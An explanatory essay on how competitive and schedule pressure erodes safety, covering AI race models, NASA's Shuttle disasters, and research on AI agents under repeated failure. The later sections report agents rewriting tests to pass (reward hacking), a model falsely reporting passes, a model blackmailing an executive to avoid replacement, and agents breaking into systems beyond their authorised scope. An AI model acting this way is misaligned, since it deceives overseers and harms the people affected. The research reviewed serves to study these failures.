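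Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this for any outright win, because players can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents. The effect of position is therefore hard to isolate, since a player's position depends on both players' earlier choices. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would be a better test.

"Drives" is therefore too strong a word for what the experiment found. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the analyses were exploratory and don't isolate cause and effect. The experiment also left out the harm to others that makes the other AI race models alarming, since an unsafe winner lost only their own money. People might be more careful if they could ruin everyone, or less careful if most of the harm would fall on others.

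Fernández Domingos and Han also modeled which strategies would spread if players copied successful ones. Always choosing Safe was never stable, because a rival could choose Unsafe once, copy the other player from then on, and win by half a step at little risk. At the 90% maximum, the stable strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. This suggests that developers are more likely to keep choosing safety when they can see a rival cutting corners and respond.

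### Agreements to slow down

To make a race safer, Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity between teams, for instance by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, which would also leave fewer teams. Teams could then agree to take more precautions than they would choose alone.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing if both sides gain enough. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the pact can work depends on how far behind the laggard is.

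A moratorium would go further. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to stop short of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs can show when this might happen. Suppose two countries with an enmity of 0.8 both value the present situation at 0.6, are equally likely to win if both race, and face the same chance of disaster whether one or both race.

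| Chance of disaster | A country's choice | Value if the rival stops | Value if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50% | Race | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20% | Stop | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 20% | Race | 0.80 | 0.48 |

If the chance of disaster is 50%, each country wants to stop as long as the other does, so it mainly needs to be confident that its rival has stopped. If the chance is 20%, each would rather race whatever the other does, although both would be better off stopping. An agreement would then need penalties for breaking it or rewards for keeping it. Two governments that disagree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether a moratorium needs enforcement.

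Some prominent statements from 2026 put more weight on winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's claim in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A month earlier, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals.

Trump's slogan describes a race in which the winner takes everything and losing is intolerable, which is the most dangerous kind of race in the models. If rival governments believe the slogan, they have more reason to cut safety to avoid losing.

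Slowing a rival, as Zuckerberg suggested, is different from slowing down together, and the models predict different effects. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a larger lead can tempt a hostile and capable laggard to gamble. Restrictions on a rival are therefore more likely to reduce the danger if they leave the rival little hope of catching up and the leader uses the extra time for safety. They could increase the danger if they make the rival more hostile without slowing it much.

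Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety both on its own and in cooperation with others. They argue that a race could leave the United States behind, start a war or end with people losing control of AI altogether. In their view, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American rush to stay ahead could start a race. Even if China is determined to race, the United States could take some extra precautions while it has a clear lead, but fewer as China got closer.

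## Safety programmes that miss their own targets

An organisation's own production target can push it to cut safety, just as a race can. A factory or a space agency that misses its target can often raise output within days by postponing maintenance, training or checks. Postponing this work does harm later and makes the next shortfall larger.

### The capability trap

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) call this loop the capability trap. They based the idea on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors.

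In their account, managers who want more output can get people to work harder or improve the process. Harder work helps at once, but only for as long as it continues. An improvement, such as removing the cause of a defect, makes every later hour more productive, but it can take months, or years in a complex process like product development. When people have no spare hours left, they take time from maintenance and improvement. Output rises at first, because a machine usually keeps running for a while after someone skips its service. Then the process deteriorates, the shortfall returns and managers demand more work.

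Suppose a workshop has 50 hours in each period to divide between output and upkeep, and that

output = capability × output hours

next period's capability = 0.9 × capability + 0.01 × upkeep hours

If capability starts at 1, ten hours of upkeep replace exactly what wears away, and the other 40 hours produce 40 units. The workshop can continue like this indefinitely. Then its managers raise the target to 44 units. The table compares two responses. In one, the workshop cuts upkeep just enough to meet the target. In the other, it doubles upkeep for two periods and then does just enough to keep capability steady.

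| Period | Upkeep hours if it cuts | Capability if it cuts | Output if it cuts | Upkeep hours if it invests | Capability if it invests | Output if it invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 44.0 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.96 | 44.0 | 20.0 | 1.10 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.91 | 44.0 | 11.9 | 1.19 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.83 | 41.5 | 11.9 | 1.19 | 45.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 37.3 | 11.9 | 1.19 | 45.3 |
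| 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 33.6 | 11.9 | 1.19 | 45.3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.60 | 30.2 | 11.9 | 1.19 | 45.3 |

The workshop meets its target for three periods by cutting upkeep. In the fourth, it puts all its hours into output and still misses the target, and by the fifth it produces less than it did before the push.

Over the first six periods, both plans produce about 244 units. A manager who expects to move on by then has no reason to invest, and one whose boss judges her after three periods would look much worse if she invested. Escaping the trap by going back to ten hours of upkeep in the fifth period would also immediately cut the workshop's output from 37.3 to 29.9.

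Slower decay makes the cause harder to see. If capability decayed by 2% a period instead of 10%, and upkeep restored it a fifth as fast, the workshop could meet the target for eleven periods before missing it. By then, few people would blame a decision made so long ago.

Repenning and Sterman describe how managers can draw the wrong lesson from such a delay. Suppose a team needs six more productive hours per person each week. Under pressure, people gain two hours by shortening their breaks and four by cutting back on training and improvement. The managers see only the six-hour gain, conclude that their staff had been slacking, and overestimate the effect of pressure by a factor of three. When output falls months later, they assume that people have started slacking again.

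Staff can reinforce this mistake by hiding problems. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each overstated progress and hoped someone else's defects would be discovered first.

There is some evidence from the chemicals company Du Pont that organisations can escape this pattern. In 1991 it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, but its uptime was 10–15% lower. A team at the company turned a simulation of the problem into a game in which employees ran a plant and saw what happened when they postponed maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not.

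The plants may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their managers. Repenning and Sterman built their theory partly from the cases they use to illustrate it, so those cases aren't an independent test. But the BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, had the early setback that the theory predicts. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme. Later, the average time between pump failures increased from 12 months to 58.

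### When safety rules wear away

Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, built a related simulation of workplace safety. In their model, pressure weakens the habit of following safety rules. Following the rules takes time, so people do it less when work piles up. They do it more when they feel in danger or when managers react to a rise in incidents, including near misses.

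In one simulation, the workload rose permanently by 5%. Incidents increased, managers enforced the rules, the organisation added staff, and the incident rate returned almost to its starting level. In another, the workload varied randomly around a constant average. After about 20 months, a chance surge in work started a slow decline in rule-following from which the organisation never fully recovered.

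The decline happened because the organisation based its staffing on how long jobs took. When people cut corners in a busy month, jobs took less time, so the organisation planned for fewer staff. Anyone who then tried to follow the rules again fell behind. The need for more staff was obvious when work rose permanently, but not when it rose in a series of small surges.

The most effective policy was to employ enough people to follow every rule, even when some rules weren't being followed. This kept incidents low and steady, but each person got less work done. Better rules alone did much less, because managers relaxed as incidents fell and people then followed the improved rules less often.

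Lyneis and Madnick modelled a generic organisation and did not fit the model to accident records. Their results therefore show how safety could erode under ordinary variations in workload, but not how often it does.

### The Space Shuttle's flight rate

NASA's Space Shuttle programme kept missing its flight targets. The agency originally planned up to 60 flights a year, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditor. It had cut its goal to 24 by January 1986, when the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven.

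| Measure | Flights a year |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Up to 60 |
| Goal for 1990, published in 1985 | 24 |
| Scheduled for 1986 | 15 |
| Flown in 1985 | 9 |
| Most that the two training simulators could support | 12–15 |
| Planned maximum after the accident | 16 |
| Sustainable with the three remaining shuttles | 8–10 |

The last figure, from a post-accident assessment published by the National Academies Press, assumed enough spare parts and no further losses. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that even nine flights had strained the system and that NASA probably could not have flown 15 in 1986.

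Much of what the Commission found resembles the capability trap. NASA needed to automate and standardise its flight preparations to reach 24 flights a year, but it devoted only the time and money left over from current flights to this work. Many contract staff at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the accident, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen during an attempted launch of another shuttle.

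NASA also postponed buying spare parts. Deferring $11.2 million of purchases in the 1986 financial year would have cost $11.2 million in 1987 and another $21.6 million in 1988. To keep flying, technicians took parts from one shuttle and put them in another, including 45 of about 300 parts that Challenger needed before its last flight. Each swap took roughly twice the work and risked damaging both shuttles. The practice would have ended within months because the flight schedule would have left no idle shuttle to take parts from.

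None of this proves that the flight rate caused the accident. The physical cause was the failure of an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets, and the Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. But the flight rate had made it harder to learn from earlier flights. NASA held the main readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found eroded O-rings. Their findings came too late for the formal review process, although one NASA centre had them the day before the launch.

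The Commission said the country's dependence on the Shuttle had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often. It told NASA to set a flight rate that matched the agency's resources, according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*.

NASA was again under schedule pressure when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA was trying to restore its credibility with the White House and Congress by launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when NASA chose it in 2001, but delays used up the spare time. By late summer 2002, meeting it would have required ten flights in less than 16 months.

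NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. To recover lost time, the space station programme reduced some tests and planned a third shift. Senior managers told the Board there was no undue pressure. Many of the people doing the work disagreed, and the Board thought the evidence supported them.

### Deviations that came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a different account in *NASA Cultures* (2006). She argues that in the years before each accident, engineers and managers gradually came to accept technical problems that the design did not allow. She calls this the normalisation of deviance.

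O-ring erosion first appeared on the second Shuttle flight. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the seal could tolerate more, and approved the next flight. That approval became a precedent for the next one. Warnings were easy to discount. Flights with damage alternated with flights that had little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem, and the worst damage happened in conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage was so common that people took it as a sign the system was working as expected.

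Foam loss followed a similar course. The specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris, but foam or other debris hit the Shuttle on every flight. Because NASA had always expected to replace some of the heat-resistant tiles between flights, staff treated foam damage as a maintenance job from the start. In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off and damaged a booster. NASA gave its engineers until after two more missions to explain why the foam had come off, and Columbia was destroyed on the second of those missions.

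At the review before the first of those missions, NASA's safety office presented an estimated 99% chance that foam would not come off the same part of the tank. The Board later put the chance of losing foam there at about 10% per flight. The earlier calculation had left out several known losses and included the equivalent part on the other side of the tank, which had never been seen to lose foam.

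In the capability trap, managers know they are missing a target and demand more, whereas in Vaughan's account engineers stop seeing a shortfall because their idea of acceptable performance has moved. She stresses that the engineers mostly followed the rules, which made them more confident that flying was safe.

NASA was already treating foam damage as a maintenance issue in 1981 and had called a large loss of foam an "accepted risk" by 1992, long before anyone chose the Node 2 date. That date can explain at most the last few decisions, which supports Vaughan on one point. But she doesn't dismiss schedule pressure. She says NASA stopped flights to fix clearly dangerous problems but would not give up time and money to investigate ambiguous ones that the Shuttle seemed to be surviving.

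The two explanations are fairly compatible, since pressure can discourage the investigation that would show a deviation is dangerous. But the official report on Columbia isn't independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she worked for the inquiry and wrote most of one of the report's main chapters. The explanations also suggest different remedies. A lower flight rate would have given engineers more time, but if they no longer regarded foam as a threat, they might have spent that time on something else.

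### What to do after a failed safety test

An organisation whose system fails a safety test can repair the system, test it again, lower the standard or stop. NASA has done all four at different times.

| Response | What changes | Example from the Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The system | After debris from a booster's nose cap damaged a shuttle in 1988, NASA switched to an improved coating |
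| Retest | Nothing | After the foam loss in October 2002, NASA flew again without changing the tank |
| Lower the bar | The success threshold | Managers reclassified foam strikes from a threat to the crew to an accepted risk |
| Stop | Whether anyone uses the system | NASA halted flights to fix a cracked fuel duct |

Repair is the obvious choice when engineers know the cause of a failure, but otherwise they may fix the wrong thing. NASA drilled holes in the foam to release trapped gas, but later experiments suggested that other mechanisms caused the foam loss. After a bad case in 1997, NASA spent nine flights testing changes to another part of the tank, then declared that foam loss had fallen to an acceptable level. The Board found that the changes had only returned foam loss to the level of earlier flights.

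Retesting makes sense if the first result might have been bad luck or a fault in the test. The danger is that an unsafe system will eventually pass by chance. If each test is independent and the system has a 10% chance of passing, its chance of passing at least one of ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing each independent test, it has about a 90% chance of passing at least once in 22 tests, even if nobody improves it. To keep the overall chance at 10% over ten attempts, the test would have to be strict enough that an unsafe system passed each attempt only about 1% of the time.

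A reported pass is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tests came before it. Suppose half of all systems are safe and pass 95% of the time, while the rest are unsafe and pass 10% of the time.

| What an outsider knows | Chance that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| It passed its only test | 90% |
| It failed once and then passed | 35% |
| It passed at least one of ten tests | 61% |
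| It passed exactly one of ten tests | Almost zero |

Retests do no harm as long as the developer reports the failures too. Half of all systems are safe to begin with, so a reader who hears only that a system passed at least once in ten attempts learns little about whether it is safe. If the reader sees all ten results and only one is a pass, the system is almost certainly unsafe.

Real tests are rarely fully independent. If a system fails for the same reason each time, retesting it won't help it pass. Retesting is most misleading when the tester can keep changing details that affect the result but have little to do with safety, such as the wording of a question.

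Relaxing a safety standard can be reasonable if it was set at the wrong level. The Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, and debris hit them harder than that on every flight. A standard that every flight fails can't be used to tell a dangerous flight from an ordinary one. But NASA never replaced it with a standard based on the debris that was likely to hit the tiles. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, had warned that engineers under pressure to fly on time tend to alter safety criteria subtly, using arguments that seem logical.

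One way to judge a new threshold is to ask whether the organisation would have adopted it if the system had passed the old one. If the only new information is that the system failed, the change is probably an excuse.

### Two decisions by AI developers

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable AI. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would be less able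 to do useful safety research.

Anthropic moved a threshold and also changed what would happen if it missed one. Its argument has some force, because a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the new condition makes a pause least likely in a close race, which is when danger is greatest in most of the race models. Anthropic also has to judge its own lead. If every developer adopted the same rule, none would pause in a close race, even if all preferred to pause together.

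In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

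OpenAI's decision to stop after a failure doesn't make it more cautious than Anthropic, which relaxed a commitment. Anthropic removed a promise about hypothetical future failures, and it has still paused some work since then. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI made no lasting promise when it shelved one model, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it gave up much less than it would have by pausing all development.

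A pledge also offers different protection from a decision to stop. A company that makes a pledge tells rivals and the public in advance what it will do, but it can withdraw the pledge when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did. A decision to stop takes effect immediately, but it is little guide to what the company will do next time. "Confident" is also a loose condition for resuming, because outsiders have no threshold to check. If OpenAI eventually releases GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders will need to know what it repaired, how many times it repeated the tests and whether it changed the standard.

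### Drastic plans when prospects look poor

Some AI safety researchers think humanity is likely to fail at what matters most, by building AI far more capable than people without being able to control it. If survival is all that matters and nothing safer is likely to work, the argument for gambling at long odds seems to apply, but these researchers disagree about whether it does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* (2022) that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI, and that people should aim to improve its chances slightly, which he called dying with more dignity. He published the essay around April Fools' Day, but its pessimism was serious. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts about as much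 as raising it from 50% to 67%, since each roughly doubles the odds.

This gives people a reason to work on small improvements even if they expect to fail. It does not rule out reckless plans, because a reckless plan that doubled the odds would earn as much dignity as a careful one that did the same. Yudkowsky argued against reckless plans because he thought they usually make things worse. He criticised people who justify an implausible scheme by saying that everyone will die anyway if it fails. Someone who assumes one lucky break tends to assume another, and soon they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. A plan that needs three independent pieces of luck, each with a 10% chance, has a one in a thousand chance of working.

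But Yudkowsky also believed that survival would probably require a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building AI that could destroy humanity. His usual example was using an advanced AI to destroy the world's graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI. He said this illustrated the scale of action required and was not what he would actually recommend.

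*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, objects to plans in which one group uses AI to shut down all the others by force, for instance by hacking their computers or destroying their hardware. Such a plan would frighten rivals and governments, and give them good reason to distrust the group or act against it. The group would also struggle to recruit people who were willing to attack other organisations yet could trust one another with enormous power. These harms would begin when the group formed its plan, long before it had an AI capable of carrying it out.

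Critch also thought the argument for pivotal acts had a gap. Even if someone has to stop dangerous AI projects, it doesn't follow that a single developer has to do it. A developer could demonstrate the danger publicly and leave governments to enforce limits. In *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes* (2022), he suggested that many people and institutions could bring about the necessary change through separate actions.

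Yudkowsky argued against this kind of proposal in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Because the necessary chips are everywhere and knowledge spreads quickly, he expected several other groups to be able to build a dangerous system within a few years of the first. He also argued that an AI weak enough to be safe without much effort would be too weak to stop them. He concluded that a gradual process would leave too much time for someone to make a fatal mistake.

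Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger without any single decisive act. They could speed up safety research, provide convincing evidence of the risks and take up opportunities that a dangerous system might otherwise use to grow quickly.

Much of the disagreement over drastic plans is about how likely humanity is to survive without them. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of success, and failure would destroy the cooperation on which every other hope depends. Someone who puts the chance of survival without the plan at 1% will see it as an improvement, while someone who puts it at 20% will see it as a catastrophe, even if they agree about everything else. People should therefore estimate humanity's chance of survival without the plan at least as carefully as the plan's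 chance of success.

The danger increases when several groups can act alone. Suppose a drastic plan is a bad idea, but each of ten groups has an independent 10% chance of being pessimistic enough to try it. The chance that at least one will try it is then 65%, just as an unsafe system is likely to pass at least one of ten tests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. A group that is alone in favouring a drastic plan therefore has reason to doubt its own estimate.

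## AI agents that keep failing at a task

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting it. Like a person or an organisation, it can repeatedly fall short of a goal, such as getting its code to pass a set of tests. It may then keep looking for an honest solution, report that it can't find one, or rewrite the tests so that its code passes. Rewriting the tests is an example of reward hacking, which means meeting the measure of success without doing the intended task.

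### Tests that no honest program can pass

When an agent passes an ordinary coding test, someone has to read its code to find out whether it cheated. Researchers can avoid this by setting an impossible task, which an agent can pass only by cheating. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used ImpossibleBench, a collection of coding problems whose tests contradict each other. One test might require a program's output to contain 0001 while another requires the same output to contain 0003.

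Agents should report that the tests conflict, but they often delete the failing test or write code that just returns the answer needed to pass it, although the instructions discourage this. Qwen, one of the models in the study, edited the test and gave reasons such as a typo. The test was faulty, but the instructions had told the model not to modify it.

An honest attempt at an impossible task can't pass, so an agent that values only passing has nothing to gain from trying honestly again. These tasks show how agents behave when honest work can't succeed, but agents may cheat at a different rate on ordinary work. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also used programming problems that had honest solutions but came with a forbidden function that returned the answer. After 23 failures on a difficult problem, the model GPT-OSS-20B wrote that it couldn't produce a solution and might use the function.

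### The "desperate" direction in Claude

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, meaning that the activations shift that way when the text involves the concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions corresponding to emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked in four steps:

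1. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each emotion.
2. They recorded the model's activations on the stories and averaged them for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text.

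The resulting "desperate" direction favoured words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the study, describes how the reading along this direction changed while Claude tried to write a program to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first program was correct but too slow. The reading was low during this attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when Claude considered cheating. Claude then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that worked for them but not for lists in general. The reading fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

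This example can't show that the direction caused the cheating. The direction also responds to text about other people, so it might only have reflected how desperate the situation looked. The researchers therefore changed the activations while the model worked, a technique called steering. Strengthening the "desperate" direction increased reward hacking across a set of similar impossible tasks, and strengthening the "calm" direction reduced it.

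When the researchers steered Claude by weakening "calm", it sometimes produced outbursts in capital letters as it cheated. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes stayed methodical, so someone reading only the text could miss the change.

The "desperate" direction affects more than responses to failure. In another test, an early version of the model read company emails and learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used the affair to blackmail the executive in 22% of runs, and strengthening the direction raised that rate. The model had not repeatedly failed at a task, so the direction may matter whenever a situation looks urgent or threatening. Anthropic reports that the released version rarely uses blackmail.

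None of this shows that Claude feels desperate, though the steering results are still evidence about its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour like that of a person influenced by an emotion, and stress that the term doesn't imply any experience. The directions track whichever emotion matters to the passage the model is processing, including the emotions of a fictional character. The researchers found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activations.

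### A direction for a task that is going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked for something more specific than desperation. They studied three models that anyone can download: Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. The models wrote stories about 50 ordinary tasks, such as tuning a piano or tracking down a software fault. In some stories the work was going well, and in others repairs kept failing and the remaining work kept growing. The prompts banned emotional content and any statement of how the work was going, and none of the stories involved cheating. The researchers then calculated

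direction = average activations on "going badly" stories − average activations on "going well" stories

They also removed patterns common in neutral dialogue. To check the direction, they told each model that its fix had failed the tests for the *N*th time and that the test run had taken *M* seconds. The reading rose with *N*, then flattened at about ten failures. Increasing *M* had no comparable effect, so the reading did not simply reflect larger numbers in the prompt.

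The clearest link between the reading and cheating came from Qwen on an impossible coding task. The researchers compared 48 runs in which it cheated with 48 in which it didn't. In the runs with cheating, the average reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before Qwen first edited a test. Over the matching turns in the other runs, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

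In a randomly chosen pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the reading rose more in the cheating run about 77% of the time. But the level of the reading was a poor warning sign, because in 73% of honest runs it also reached the level at which Qwen typically cheated. Monitoring the rise within each run would work better than setting an alarm at that level, although it would still misclassify many runs.

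After Qwen cheated, the reading fell from a peak of 6.5% to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level on a solvable task. In the honest runs, it was still 5.6% at the end. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that rewarding the cheat during training could strengthen the tendency to cheat after repeated failure, which would resemble how the rats' bursts of responses continued because they brought the food back. The researchers didn't train any models to test this idea.

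### What happens when researchers change the reading

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered the models by changing their activations like this:

*h*′ = *h* + α|*h*|*v*

Here *h* is the original activations, |*h*| is their overall size, *v* is the "going badly" direction scaled to a length of one, and α is the strength of the change. A negative α weakens the direction. The table shows the results for Qwen on an impossible task where it normally cheated in 97% of runs. The last column gives the share of replies after a failed test in which Qwen pointed out the contradiction, counting only runs without cheating.

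| Strength of the change (α) | Runs with cheating | Replies pointing out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

On another impossible task, Qwen normally cheated in 41% of runs. Strengthening the direction raised the rate to 75% at an α of 0.125 and to 87% at an α of 0.25.

Strengthening the direction, which the researchers describe as adding pressure, made Qwen give up on honest fixes sooner and edit the test instead, though its replies pointed out the contradiction just as often. When the direction was weakened to −0.25, Qwen persisted longer. Where it still cheated, it typically did so at turn 62 instead of turn 45. Otherwise, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit.

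Trying harder could not help here, because no honest fix could pass. Qwen would have done better to report the conflict and stop. Reducing the pressure to cheat is only part of the solution, since an agent that never cheats can still waste all its attempts on an impossible task.

At the strongest setting, Qwen stopped cheating because it no longer registered its shortfall, not because it had closed or accepted it. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving a message that it had failed. Such an agent might look honest in a count of cheating while giving its users false reports. A solvable task would not reveal the problem, because Qwen solved the ordinary version of the same task in all 20 runs at this setting, so a report of success was correct.

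Weakening other directions also reduced cheating, but by less. At an α of −0.25, weakening desperation lowered the rate on the first task from 97% to 64%, and weakening a direction for impossible tasks lowered it to 80%. Weakening nostalgia lowered it to 83%, so part of the drop may come from disturbing the model rather than from anything related to failure. However, a random direction left the rate unchanged.

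The changes were also much larger than those in ordinary runs. At an α of 0.25, the researchers raised Qwen's reading by about ten times as much as it rose naturally. They steered at only one of the model's many layers, which could understate the direction's natural effect, but they conclude that its natural variation probably explains only part of the cheating.

### Models that don't fit the pattern

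The evidence for a link between the direction and cheating is weaker in GPT-OSS. On the solvable problems with the forbidden function, the direction's reading was high both when the model cheated and when it failed honestly, so it did not distinguish the two. Weakening the direction reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but strengthening it had no clear effect.

Even the reduction in cheating may have little to do with the direction. In a planned comparison, one of two random directions left cheating at its normal rate, but the other cut it to one run in 146. The second also tripled the length of the model's output and raised its rate of honest solutions to 60%. GPT-OSS may therefore cheat less when it reasons for longer, whatever the cause. This persistence is more useful than Qwen's because the problems GPT-OSS faced could be solved honestly.

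Gemma fits the pattern on one task but not on another. On an impossible coding task, weakening the direction reduced cheating from 42% to 20%. When the direction was strengthened, the rate was 56%, but that rise could be chance because each setting had only about 50 runs. In the other task, Gemma wrote a document for a client while a reviewer kept rejecting its work and showing it where to find a competitor's version. Steering did not clearly change how often Gemma copied that version.

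Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the direction affects cheating only when the model treats the act as forbidden. The instructions in the document task did not clearly forbid using the competitor's work, and in most runs where the model cheated, it opened that work after at most one rejection. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. They could test it by adding a clear prohibition to the same task.

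They also suggest that pressure could help explain events like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a very difficult cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But METR, an independent evaluator, judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

### Investing in a failing division

The coding experiments measure rule-breaking after failure. Research on escalation of commitment instead asks whether a model puts more money into a project because it chose the project or has already paid for it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) is an early test of this on one OpenAI model, o4-mini, adapted from Staw's experiment. The table shows how much of the $20 million o4-mini gave to the part of the company that had received the first investment.

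| Who made the first investment | That part did badly | That part did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.7 million | $14.4 million |
| A predecessor | $5.2 million | $14.2 million |

Staw's students had put the most money into their own failing choices, but o4-mini put slightly less into its own than into a predecessor's.

Barkett and colleagues also had o4-mini advise an executive. In 500 runs, it never supported a plan to put more money into the same part of the company after bad results. But it supported such a plan in only 5.6% of runs after good results, so it may have been quick to reject the executive's plans rather than good at spotting bad investments.

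The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. After three rounds of messages, 99.2% of pairs escalated if the copies were equals, compared with 46.2% if one made the decision and the other only advised. Two equals could reinforce each other's first suggestion. However, the paper also gives 0.462 and 0.992 as the two groups' average shares of money for consumer products, the same numbers as their escalation rates. Groups with those averages could not produce the reported overall average of 0.487. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the difference between the two kinds of pairs needs to be replicated.

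In the last experiment, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed one part of a company for more than twenty years. That part was now declining while a competing one gained momentum. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and risked losing his job. His stock options also depended on the declining part. On average, the model gave that part 69% of a $50 million budget.

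This result doesn't isolate a bias, because the stock options gave the executive a financial reason to support the declining part of the company. He could be acting in his own interest at the company's expense, like the owners of a failing bank who gamble with the insurer's money. The model may also have been playing the character convincingly. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split of the budget, not with a version of the story without the personal pressures. A better experiment would tie the options to the whole company in some runs, and vary the character's history and job security separately.

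### Dead ends and newer models

Another difficulty is that models have probably read about the classic experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether naming an experiment changes the results for gpt-oss-120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, the model had to compare the lengths of lines after several others had given the same wrong answer. The model never repeated the wrong answer when the prompt presented the exercise as a routine task, but did so in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment.

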